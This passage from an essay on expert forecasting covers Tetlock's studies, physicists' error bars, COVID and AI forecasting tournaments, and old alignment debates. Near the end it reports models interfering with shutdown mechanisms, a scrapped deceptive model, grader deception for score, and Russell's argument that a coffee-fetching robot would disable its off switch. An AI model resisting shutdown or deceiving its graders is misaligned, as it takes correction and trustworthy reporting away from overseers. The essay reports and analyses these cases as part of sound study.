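The experts weren't very accurate either. Tetlock told Van Nuys that they did somewhat better than chance, but worse than simple rules such as predicting that nothing would change. Lehrer, a journalist, exaggerated when he wrote that a chimp throwing darts would have beaten the vast majority of them. People who retell the study rarely mention that Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts.

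Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock helped the chimp by asking hard questions and leaving out silly answers. No question offered growth of a million per cent as an answer, for example, which an economist would have known to reject. This is a good explanation of why the experts barely beat the chimp, but a weaker excuse for their overconfidence, because people who find a question hard can always give a lower probability.

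Tetlock asked specialists on Russia and specialists on South Africa about each other's countries as well as their own, and found little difference in how accurately they predicted. Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock's conclusion that there is no reason to think distinguished political scientists read emerging situations better than attentive readers of the New York Times. If the same is true of AI, a well-read physicist may be as good as an alignment specialist at predicting whether companies will slow down, though not necessarily at predicting whether a training method will work.

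Optimists and pessimists both expected too much change. In Tetlock's *The problem with punditry*, the optimists gave a 65% probability to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and the pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time. The pessimists' record is a weaker reason to call Hinton alarmist than to doubt people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, because his usual figure is nearer to 12% than to 70%.

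Tetlock's averages could support either raising or lowering a figure like Hinton's 10% chance of catastrophe. Someone who gives that figure is 90% confident of avoiding catastrophe. If experts who are 90% confident should usually be only 70% confident, the chance of catastrophe should go up to 30%. If experts exaggerate the chance of dramatic change, it should go down.

Two of his simple rules give very different forecasts for AI. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other that recent trends will continue. The trend points to much more capable systems, but we can't tell from it whether anyone will be able to align them.

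### One big idea

Begley reports that having a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information made no difference to accuracy, but style of thinking did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who piece together many smaller ones. Foxes did better on both calibration and discrimination. According to Collins, when an event surprised them, foxes also changed their beliefs more, by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' theorem required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

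Foxes did badly when Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. The experts' probabilities at first added up to 1, as they should. After Tetlock divided the possible futures into detailed scenarios with elections, referendums and recessions, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average and 2.09 among foxes. A scientist who lists many routes to an AI catastrophe and adds up their probabilities could overestimate p(doom) in the same way.

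Begley describes fame as the best predictor of how accurate experts were, with those the media celebrated most doing worst. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) point out in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* that experts who gave more interviews and advised more policymakers also tended to be more overconfident. Tetlock thought the causation probably ran both ways, because overconfident people are more quotable and may also seek more attention. But these tendencies were fairly weak. In Tetlock's book, the correlation between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight is 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. A listener who knows only that an expert is famous should trust that expert a little less.

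Fame in the media is also different from a Turing Award, which a committee gives for work that other scientists have checked. Still, prizes may favour hedgehogs. Tetlock told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the last 50 years, even though they predicted less accurately than foxes on average. Suppose 100 scientists each devote a career to an unpopular idea and ten of the ideas work. Those ten scientists will look far-sighted even if they were only lucky, in which case each one's next unpopular idea will also have a one in ten chance of working.

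Hinton and LeCun kept working on neural networks for years when most AI researchers had little interest in them. Their success was not just luck, since they could explain their reasons and had results to show along the way. But the stubbornness that helped them then could make it harder for them to notice a mistake about alignment. Hinton, at least, can change his mind, since he said in 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more.

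### Physicists' error bars

Physicists routinely state their uncertainty in numbers, which political experts rarely have to do. A published measurement of a particle's mass, for example, comes with an error bar that indicates how far off the value might be. Henrion and Fischhoff (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, a reprint of a 1986 paper, checked these error bars against better values. If the error bars were accurate, only 2% of the better values would fall outside a 98% range. For 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% did. In seven smaller sets of measurements, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

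In a much larger test, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If the error bars were right and the errors followed the usual bell curve, two measurements would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about six times in ten million. The actual rate was 2.4% in particle physics, 2.0% in medicine and 3.3% in nuclear physics. Even national standards laboratories, which specialise in accurate measurement, had a rate of 6.2%.

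Bailey attributes the large disagreements mostly to mistakes and to influences nobody had thought of. For the first five years of experiments at LEP, a particle collider near Geneva, physicists didn't realise that electric trains were affecting their measurements of the Z boson's mass. Current from the railway was leaking through the collider's vacuum pipe.

The physicists did well by ordinary standards. When psychologists ask people for ranges they are 98% sure contain the true value, the ranges typically miss it 20% to 45% of the time. But a physicist measuring a particle has data, a theory of the instrument and rivals who will repeat the experiment, and has none of these when estimating p(doom). The error bars also came from research teams' published calculations, and neither paper compares prize-winners with anyone else. Still, a physicist is unlikely to be better calibrated about AI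 than about particles.

### Experts and laypeople in the pandemic

Experts' off-the-cuff forecasts are closer to what scientists say about AI in interviews. In April 2020, Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople four questions about COVID-19. For each question, they gave a best guess and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The last two columns of the table give the share of people whose range contained the answer.

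| Question, as of the end of 2020 | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Laypeople's median guess | Experts' ranges | Laypeople's ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| Infections in the UK | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

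If people had been well calibrated, their ranges would have contained three of the four answers on average. The experts' ranges contained 1.8 and the laypeople's 0.5. Laypeople who had scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so being good with numbers didn't make up for knowing less about epidemics.

The researchers recruited the experts through social media, and only 19 of them were epidemiologists. Most of the others were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians. The four questions also overlap, and the answers to three of them depend on one research team's estimates of how often the infection was fatal. But a survey of specialists in the United States had a similar result. In mid-March 2020, 18 infectious disease modellers predicted how many cases the country would have reported by 29 March. The actual total was higher than 15 of them had thought plausible.

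Knowing more doesn't always make people better calibrated. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, asked 43 information technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, 40 questions. For each, people gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. Half the questions were about the technology industry and half about the university, so each group was expert on one half. The midpoints of the experts' ranges were closer to the truth, but the ranges were also narrower, so they missed about as often as the novices'. In a second experiment, people wrongly expected experts to be much less overconfident than novices. A listener with that expectation will trust a scientist's narrow range too much, although its midpoint may well be a useful estimate.

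Experts are often overconfident, but not always. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 studies in which professionals answered questions in their own fields by giving ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer. In every study, fewer than 90% of the ranges did. But weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether they were right, are well calibrated, and a study of over 3,500 forecasts by intelligence analysts found them underconfident, possibly because analysts have to answer for their mistakes. Scientists who give a p(doom) rarely face that kind of pressure, because any figure below 100% could have been reasonable if no catastrophe happens, and a catastrophe may leave nobody to check.

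*An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025) suggests a rule for widening one's own ranges, and a listener who suspects that a scientist's range is too narrow could apply it too. Suppose a scientist gives even odds that superintelligence will arrive 5 to 20 years from now. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of that range is 10 years, and each end is a factor of 2 away. The rule raises that factor to the power of 1.5, giving about 2.8, so the range becomes roughly 3.5 to 28 years. The power of 1.5 is only a rule of thumb, and a policymaker with scored forecasts from the same scientist could work out a better one.

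### Feeling like an expert

Winning a Nobel Prize doesn't teach scientists anything about AI, but it may make them feel more expert, and journalists certainly treat them as if they were. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning studied the effects of feeling expert. In one experiment, they asked 100 people how much they knew about personal finance and about specific financial terms. Three of the terms, "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit", were made up. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms, regardless of how much they really knew.

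Psychologists call this overclaiming. In another of the experiments, people who took an easy geography quiz felt more knowledgeable about geography and then claimed to know more places that don't exist. This experiment most closely resembles the effect of a prize, because the quiz made people feel more expert without teaching them much.

In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) pooled 17 studies of overclaiming, which means claiming to know about things that don't exist. People who knew more about a subject overclaimed slightly less, while people who felt more expert overclaimed more. Eminent scientists probably know a lot and feel expert in their own fields, but outside those fields they may still feel expert without having the knowledge. Nobody has tested this on laureates, but it would be easy to test on AI researchers. Field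 surveyed them on how well they knew eight real concepts, and a future survey could add a couple of fake ones.

In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* (2015), Ottati, Price and colleagues proposed that feeling like an expert also makes people more dogmatic, because society allows experts to be less open-minded than others. They found that people in situations that made them feel like experts described themselves as less open to other views. This is weaker evidence than the work on overclaiming. The researchers acknowledged on Reddit (Open-Minded_Experts, *Science AMA Series*) that they relied on self-reports and didn't measure whether participants sought out opposing information. When the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman repeated some of the experiments in 2018, the effect appeared with only some of the methods of making people feel like experts. These studies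 are weak grounds for conclusions about scientists who have felt like experts for forty years.

### Clarke's rule and Rutherford's moonshine

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed a simpler rule in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). He wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. He added that in physics "elderly" means over thirty.

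The usual example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933, he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in The Times. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron hits a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which hit other nuclei. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved a chain reaction in December 1942.

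Rutherford was right about the method physicists were using at the time. They fired protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the experiments used far more energy than they released. But he wrongly concluded that every method would fail, including ones nobody had thought of yet. Anyone who says that alignment is impossible because RLHF will fail is making the same mistake.

Nobody appears to have tested Clarke's rule systematically, and famous cases can't test it because they are a biased sample. Suppose scientists call 100 things impossible and are wrong about ten. Engineers eventually build those ten. The other 90 remain unbuilt, but that never settles whether they are impossible. A person who collects only the settled cases will find that the scientists were wrong every time. Claims that something is possible have the opposite bias, because they are settled only when someone succeeds.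 The rule would therefore seem true even if scientists had no judgment at all. A fair test would need a complete list of dated claims with deadlines, including dull ones, such as that nobody will build a perpetual motion machine.

Even if Clarke's rule were sound, the result of applying it to alignment would depend on how the claim was worded. LeCun says that engineers can make advanced AI safe, which under the rule is almost certainly right. He also calls the idea of AI threatening humanity preposterous, which under the rule is very probably wrong. Someone applying the rule would accept Hinton's view that AI could take over, and reject the claim at level 10 of the difficulty scale, that aligning a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. They would conclude that alignment and catastrophe are both possible. Hinton and LeCun could both accept that and still disagree about how likely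 catastrophe is, because the rule doesn't provide a way to estimate its probability.

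## How well scientists have forecast AI

Complete lists of dated claims about AI now exist, because forecasting tournaments have asked researchers for probabilities on questions with fixed deadlines. Some of those deadlines have passed. Nearly all of the questions are about what AI systems can do. The record on alignment is less precise and consists mostly of warnings and rebuttals without deadlines, although the oldest are more than sixty years old.

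### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts. They answered 172 questions. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of these had become clear, so the organisers could score the forecasts.

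The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
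| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, the superforecasters especially. How bad this is depends on whether the four results count as four surprises or one. If they were independent, the experts' probability for all four together would be tiny:

0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

But faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. If the results were as closely linked as possible, the probability of all four would be 8.6%, the probability of the least likely one. The true figure is somewhere between that and the probability if the results were independent, so the table is good evidence that the experts underestimated language models in 2022 and weak evidence that they habitually underestimate progress.

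They also weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But like Tetlock's political experts, individual forecasters failed to beat simple rules such as predicting no change.

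The institute also found that every correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-run dangers to humanity was close to zero, so these scores give no reason to trust people who fear catastrophe more or less than people who don't. However, a real but modest correlation could easily have gone unnoticed, because 38 questions measure a person's skill only roughly, and on many of them it was enough to predict that nothing dramatic would happen. The resolved questions covered AI progress, climate technology and weapons, but not alignment.

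### Two Millennium problems in one autumn

The institute's later project comes closer to testing eminent scientists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts that includes some of the most cited AI researchers, along with prominent economists, policy specialists and technical staff from leading AI companies. Members answer new questions every month.

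In August and September 2025, the panel, known as LEAP, estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose these seven famous problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Mathematicians had solved one by 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance by 2030 at 50% or more and another quarter at 10% or less.

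AI solved two of them within fifteen months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians checked it the next day, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

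The median expert may still get a good score for 2027, because the question counts only solutions that the Clay Institute credibly reports, and the institute's rules require two years to pass after publication before it accepts one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, noticed this and gave 2% for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says that finding such a detail is "super satisfying" because it will help his Brier score. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that in early December 2026 the Clay Institute had not decided what to do about the Riemann prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said its rules predate AI. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", Mayland will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0004. If his forecast were scored on the mathematics instead, he would get 0.96, close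 to the worst possible score.

That makes it risky to quote the panel's 10% as the experts' estimate of what AI could do, because some of them were forecasting an institute's administrative process. The rule has less effect on the figure for 2030. Mayland, who knew the rule, gave 40% for that date, about twice the median.

He was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate in chemistry. In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Many of the panel's more optimistic members also cited Hassabis. One of the pessimists cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about any of the problems. A listener following Goldman's advice would have discounted Hassabis's remark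 because he has an obvious interest in making AI sound impressive. But he turned out to be nearly right, as a rival company announced its solution two months after his eighteen months ran out in July 2026.

As an insider, he also knew what his own team's models were doing. That doesn't justify believing everything company leaders say about the future. Murphy and colleagues note that leaders of AI companies predicted that human-level or superhuman AI would arrive between 2026 and 2029, which most of the panel thought was too early.

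### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Days before Alpöge's announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, was that somebody would solve the Riemann hypothesis in 2035 (Häggström 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*). In July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, rightly cautions that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date. In November they probably expected a solution somewhat earlier than 2035, but not nearly as early as 2026.

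Häggström also says that Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof. Häggström's source is another person's post on X. Even if the post is accurate, a bare year is hard to score, because Tao could have meant an even chance by 2050 or a date by which he would be fairly sure. In *Math 2.0*, a set of slides from October, Tao (2026) described an "era of proof abundance" in which people with no special expertise can get solutions to many open problems, while most problems at the frontier remain unsolved even after enormous computation. If the 2050 report is right, he understood this trend and still thought this problem was decades from being solved.

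Part of the explanation is that the decisive work was recent and private. In Alpöge's timeline, which Mowshowitz summarises, the advances that led to the proof ran from a result OpenAI published on 6 October to 16 November. Someone forecasting in mid-October could not have known how far Alpöge had got. In Hall's terms, an excellent analyst was missing part of the database. AI forecasters had the same problem. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was failing to suspect that the question was prompted by a proof that had already appeared.

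A few people were much closer. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem* is a set of notes on a conversation between the founders of Harmonic, a company that builds AI for mathematics. They guessed 2026 for Navier–Stokes and 2029 for the Riemann hypothesis, while they were still wondering whether AI would win olympiad gold in 2024 or 2025. That is impressive, but many people have guessed at these dates, and some of the guesses were bound to land near the truth. Metaculus users as a group did better on a more modest question posted by the user isinlor (2020). In late 2025 they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem. But Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which required AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof, shows a median of December 2035,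 from only 17 forecasters.

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not, by 2030, be able to write number theory papers by itself as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top mathematics journals. He stood to lose $750 or win $250, so the bet made sense for him only if he thought AI had less than a 25% chance of succeeding. He conceded the bet in August 2026, after OpenAI had published ten new results. AI had not yet written such a paper, but he expected it to do so very soon.

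Litt said in Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that in 2025 the models knew everything and still did poor research, so they seemed to be missing certain abilities. Some of these proved easier to acquire than he had expected, and others proved unnecessary because the models could compensate with superhuman strength elsewhere. He had assumed that a machine would have to do mathematics more or less as people do.

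Forecasters can also overreact to a surprise. In the week of the Riemann proof, a prediction market's odds that someone would resolve P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

### Radiologists, revenue and the length of a task

Hinton's best-known forecasting error was in the opposite direction. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since his remark. Hinton told the newspaper that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he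 had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

The distinction is reasonable, because radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and AI did become good at reading many kinds of scan. But his advice was still bad, because a hospital that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would now be short of them. Hinton knew a great deal about what neural networks could learn, but he had no special knowledge of how hospitals work.

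A survey of forecasts for 2025 shows a similar split. Around the start of that year, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, predicted the state of AI at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
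| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

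They did well on the benchmarks, apart from Cybench, but badly on the two questions about the wider world, overestimating one answer and underestimating the other. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, since a new OpenAI model raised the record from 2% to 24% around the time of the survey.

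Three-quarters of these forecasters gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that outperforms people at everything. So people who worry about catastrophe can forecast AI progress well, at least a year ahead. Too few people without this worry took part in the survey to tell whether they forecast better or worse. Forecasters who expected AI that outperforms people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

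LEAP's members had more trouble with a similar question in the spring of 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was only 18 minutes short of the experts' year-end forecast, with more than seven months left. The same experts gave even odds that a model would be able to complete 8-hour tasks by 2030.

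### Wiener, Samuel and the purpose put into the machine

No tournament has scored scientists on alignment in the same way. But in 1960 *Science* published an argument about it between two people who knew a lot about learning machines. One was Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He argued in May that a learning machine can outdo its designers and act too fast for them to intervene. In that case, he wrote, people had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is what they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". One of his examples was a checkers program that had learned to beat its author.

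Arthur Samuel of IBM replied in September with what he called a refutation. He wrote that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it derives by following the programmer's rules.

Samuel's reply is true if "what has gone in" means the code, the training data and the scoring rule, because a model's behaviour has no other source. But Wiener could have agreed with that. To refute him, Samuel needed the stronger claim that what comes out will match what the programmer wanted, and recent cases contradict it. OpenAI did not intend to build the deceptive model that it scrapped in 2026, and Evans's team did not ask for a model that praised Nazis when it trained one on insecure code. Samuel's phrase about subsidiary intentions describes the problem rather well, because a system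 that deceives its graders for a higher score is pursuing a subsidiary aim that follows from the scoring rule but that the programmer never wanted.

Wiener was right about the kind of failure to expect. His main fear, that people would be unable to intervene, is still untested, because OpenAI did intervene. But in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) he wrongly predicted that automation would cause unemployment that would make the 1930s look like "a pleasant joke". Like Hinton on radiologists, he was better at predicting what machines would be able to do than how they would affect the economy.

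Samuel, the practitioner, did worse in this exchange than the more famous generalist. He may have generalised from his own program, which was simple enough that he knew exactly how it worked.

### LeCun, Russell and the coffee robot

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that the urge to survive and dominate comes from evolution, so intelligent machines will lack it unless people build it in. Russell replied in a Facebook discussion with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If somebody might switch the robot off before it gets back, it has a reason to prevent that if it can, even without a survival instinct, because doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive.

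A small calculation clarifies both positions. The robot gets 1 point for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability *p* that someone will switch it off first. LeCun proposed adding safeguards to the objective, represented here by a penalty *c* for disabling the switch.

Leave the switch alone: 1 − *p*

Disable the switch: 1 − *c*

As Russell argues, the robot disables the switch however small *p* is if there is no penalty for doing so, but as LeCun argues, it leaves the switch alone if the penalty is larger than *p*. LeCun added that engineers would have to be very foolish to leave out such safeguards and could always add more when they saw bad behaviour. But a penalty of 0.02 is enough when *p* is 1% and too small when *p* is 50%, and it works only for the ways of disabling the switch that the engineers have thought of.

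Researchers have since tried something similar with real models. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous, and found that the models they tested complied once told plainly that shutdown took priority. Palisade then reported that some models still interfered when explicitly told not to.

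These findings count against the claim that machines won't resist shutdown unless someone designs them to. They are weaker evidence for Russell's explanation, because language models learn from human writing, which is full of people and fictional robots who don't want to die. A model might resist shutdown by imitating them rather than by reasoning that it can't finish its task when it is off. LeCun has been right on one point so far, since developers noticed the behaviour and could respond to it. He has also long held that language models are the wrong design, and would probably say that the systems he proposes would not resist shutdown, but nobody can check that until someone builds them.

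### Yudkowsky's record

Pessimists have made failed predictions too. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI reviewed the track record of MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. Garfinkel was worried that newcomers were adopting Yudkowsky's very high risk estimates on trust.

Two of Garfinkel's examples are clear misses. Around 1999, Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky's side of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that a small project could leap suddenly to overwhelming ability through insight, without much computing power. The leading systems have instead come from large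 companies that spent enormous sums on computing, and those systems improved over several years in public view.

Yudkowsky's defenders objected that he was about twenty when he made the first prediction and has since disowned what he wrote in those years. This is a good reason to give the early misses less weight. They still deserve some, because critics also see in Yudkowsky's present views the pattern Garfinkel was pointing to, of great confidence in a dramatic outcome based on an abstract argument.

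Critics also thought the review was one-sided because it collected failures without counting successes. Yudkowsky took the prospect of human-level AI seriously when few scientists did, and he was closer than Hanson on at least one point. Hanson expected progress to come from accumulating many specialised tools and a great deal of knowledge, but most of it has come from general learning methods. Yudkowsky claimed as early as 2017 that reality had turned out even more extreme than his side of that debate, though neither man described the world of 2026 very well.

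One of Yudkowsky's forecasts can be scored against another specialist's. In an exchange that began in November 2021, he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, and Christiano gave about 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky did better, but the likelihood ratio between them is only about 2. Experts in the 2022 tournament gave 8.6%, so Christiano did about as well as they did, and Yudkowsky did better. The forecast was also about capabilities, and Yudkowsky could be right about how fast AI improves but wrong about whether people can align it.

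### Whether AI would understand what people want

A larger dispute is about what the pessimists predicted. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that grants wishes literally. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which throws her out but kills her. He argued that human wishes have too many unstated conditions for anyone to write them all down. Today's chatbots can readily say that people want their mothers alive, and many readers have concluded that the pessimists were wrong.

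Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, made a more careful version of this case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He argued that GPT-4 could judge outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, so developers could use such a model to score another system's plans. He thought that MIRI's researchers had written about producing a usable description of human values as a central difficulty, and that they should admit this part had proved easier than they expected.

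Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a highly capable AI to understand what people wanted and pursue something else anyway. Earlier writing supports this. Rob Bensinger of MIRI published an essay in 2013 called *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that an AI might realise that its programmers had meant something different, and carry on because its goal was "not to do what the programmers meant when they wrote the code".

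So it is false that pessimists predicted AI would be too stupid to know what we mean. Barnett had said he wasn't accusing them of that, and his narrower point is stronger than MIRI's researchers acknowledged in their reply. Someone reading their work in 2015 would probably not have expected a model that judges everyday moral questions sensibly to arrive years before one that could overpower anybody. Developers already use such judgments in training, as in constitutional AI. Nobody knows whether the judgments would remain reliable when a much more capable system is searching for plans that score well, because it might find plans that the judging model rates highly but people would hate.

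The two sides have argued about this for years, partly because the original essays gave no date or test. A referee could have scored a prediction such as "by 2025, no AI system will be able to rate outcomes as well as a typical adult".

### From capabilities to alignment

People have drawn opposite conclusions about alignment from the same surprises in mathematics. An optimist can argue that scientists wrongly thought the Riemann hypothesis was decades away, so they may be overrating the difficulty of alignment too. A pessimist can argue that people who didn't foresee what AI would do in mathematics won't foresee what it will do to its supervisors. Häggström describes an exchange in which someone suggested that the Riemann hypothesis had simply been easier than expected, and Nate Soares of MIRI answered that finding much more efficient AI algorithms might be too. Alignment might also be easier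 than expected, and the surprise doesn't favour either guess.

Tao's slides give a reason to doubt that the optimist's version carries over fully. He says AI has succeeded in mathematics because anyone can check a proof objectively, proofs need no physical experiments, and there is plenty of good data to learn from. He says AI does much worse on tasks that are subjective or short of data. Some alignment research resembles mathematics, such as finding a faster way to search a network for signs of deception. But the central question is whether a system more capable than people will still behave well when it has the chance not to, and no one can check an answer to that the way they can check a proof. AI may therefore produce many alignment ideas long before anyone can tell which are sound.

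Some dangerous work has the same features. Tao told Green, in *Meet the ‘Mozart of maths’*, that hacking into a secure server is quite like solving a hard mathematical problem. He isn't especially worried about extinction, but he sees a serious risk of a major outage of the internet or the banking system "in the next year or so". Unlike most of what eminent scientists say about AI, this forecast has a rough deadline, so by the end of 2027 anyone will be able to see whether such an outage happened.

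Litt's mistake in forecasting capabilities may be the one most relevant to judgments about alignment, because it was an error of reasoning. He assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as a person. LeCun and Zador reasoned similarly about self-preservation. They attributed it to an evolved instinct and, because machines lack that instinct, expected machines not to try to preserve themselves. Pessimists may have made the opposite mistake, expecting machines to be less like people than they turned out to be. Much of their early work pictured a machine that started with only a goal, but the systems developers later built were first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

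Forecasts about alignment itself have erred in both directions. Samuel was too reassuring about machines' intentions, and Yudkowsky was too confident about sudden catastrophe. A handful of famous cases, like the lists of misguided laureates, can't show how often scientists in general are wrong. Without a known direction of bias, a listener can't correct a forecast by shifting it and can only be less confident in it, whether the scientist is 99% sure alignment will work out or 99% sure it won't.

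Forecasts of dates are different, because recent errors about AI's intellectual abilities have mostly been in one direction. The scientist in the earlier example had a p(doom) of 0.6%, based on a 20% chance that systems more capable than people would arrive by 2040, a 30% chance of misalignment and a 10% chance that testing would miss it. Suppose the events of 2026 persuade this scientist to raise the 20% to 60%.

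0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018, or 1.8%

The scientist's p(doom) triples even though their view of alignment hasn't changed. It should probably rise further, because researchers with less time are less likely to solve alignment before the systems arrive.

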